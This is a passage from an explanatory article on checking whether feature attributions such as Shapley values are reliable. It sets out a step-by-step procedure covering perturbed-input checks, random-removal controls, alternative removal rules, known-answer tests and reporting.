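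No variant reliably made participants' decisions more accurate or faster on difficult cases, but several made participants more confident, and conditional values did so the most. An organisation that chose its explanations by asking analysts which they liked could end up with more confident analysts who make just as many mistakes.

### A checking procedure

No single score can establish that an attribution is reliable, but an analyst can look for specific faults in the following order.

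The first step is to compare the model's outputs on perturbed and real inputs. This needs few extra runs because the attribution calculation already produces the perturbed outputs. The analyst plots them separately for small, medium and large coalitions of known features, next to the outputs for real inputs with similar values for those features, much as Frye and colleagues did for their outlier detector. If the model predicts a house price of −1000, or classifies every perturbed photograph as a crossword puzzle, the attribution partly describes bad extrapolation and should not be used to explain ordinary predictions. For a chess or Go network, the analyst can compare the outputs on a sample of altered positions with the results of a deep search. Plausible outputs don't prove that the attribution is reliable, because a random forest's predictions stay within the normal range even when they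 are wrong.

Next, the analyst measures how unusual the perturbed inputs are. For a table, the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish real rows from perturbed ones and test it on new rows. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no difference, although a weak classifier can miss one. Accuracy near 100% means that most perturbed rows are recognisably artificial. For images, the analyst can measure how far each perturbed image is from the nearest training image and compare those distances with the distances for real images held out of training. In a board game, the analyst can also count illegal and unreachable positions. If the inputs are unusual but the outputs look sensible, the attribution still depends on behaviour that training did not constrain. It may be good enough for finding bugs, but another model with the same test accuracy could produce a different attribution.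 If the inputs look normal but the outputs are wrong, the problem is in the model.

Removing random features as a control helps to show whether a model's score changed because the removed feature was important or because the altered input was unusual. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) removed parts of a description of each surveillance video, regenerated the detector's input from what was left, and measured the change in its score. Removing the chains of events that led to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing the same number of random items, although both changed the input by about the same amount. If removing an attribution's top-ranked features changes the score no more than removing equally large random sets, the ranking has little support.

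The third step is to recompute the attribution under a second removal rule. Before doing so, the analyst should repeat it under the original rule with new random draws, and use more samples if the ranking changes. Two rules that answer the same question, such as filling parts of a photograph with grey or with black, should give similar results, though agreement is reassuring only if the rules don't share a flaw. If the results differ, the attribution depends on an arbitrary choice, and the analyst should report only the findings that hold under both rules. Marginal and conditional values answer different questions, so they may disagree even when both are correct. Such a disagreement means that related features are affecting the result, and the analyst has to decide which question matters.

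The fourth step is to test the attribution on a case with a known answer. For a table, the analyst can keep the real columns, to preserve the relationships between them, and replace the label with a simple formula that uses a few of them. The analyst then trains the same type of model on this label and checks whether the attribution identifies those columns. The expected answer depends on the definition, since an unused column should get zero from marginal values but not necessarily from conditional ones. For a game, a checkmate or a completed line can provide the known answer. If the model is accurate but the attribution is wrong, the problem is in the removal rule, the estimation or the software, and the attribution of the real model is suspect too. A correct attribution is weaker evidence about the real model, which may extrapolate differently from the one trained on the formula.

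Finally, the analyst reports the removal rule and the results of the other checks. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this. For a Shapley value, a reader needs to know at least which output it explains and in what units, the list of features, the removal rule and its background data, and the sampling error. For a board game, the report should also state how the software handled illegal positions, whose turn it was and any earlier boards in the input. Without the removal rule, a reader can't interpret even the sign of an attribution. For thermometer B, the sign differed between marginal and conditional draws.
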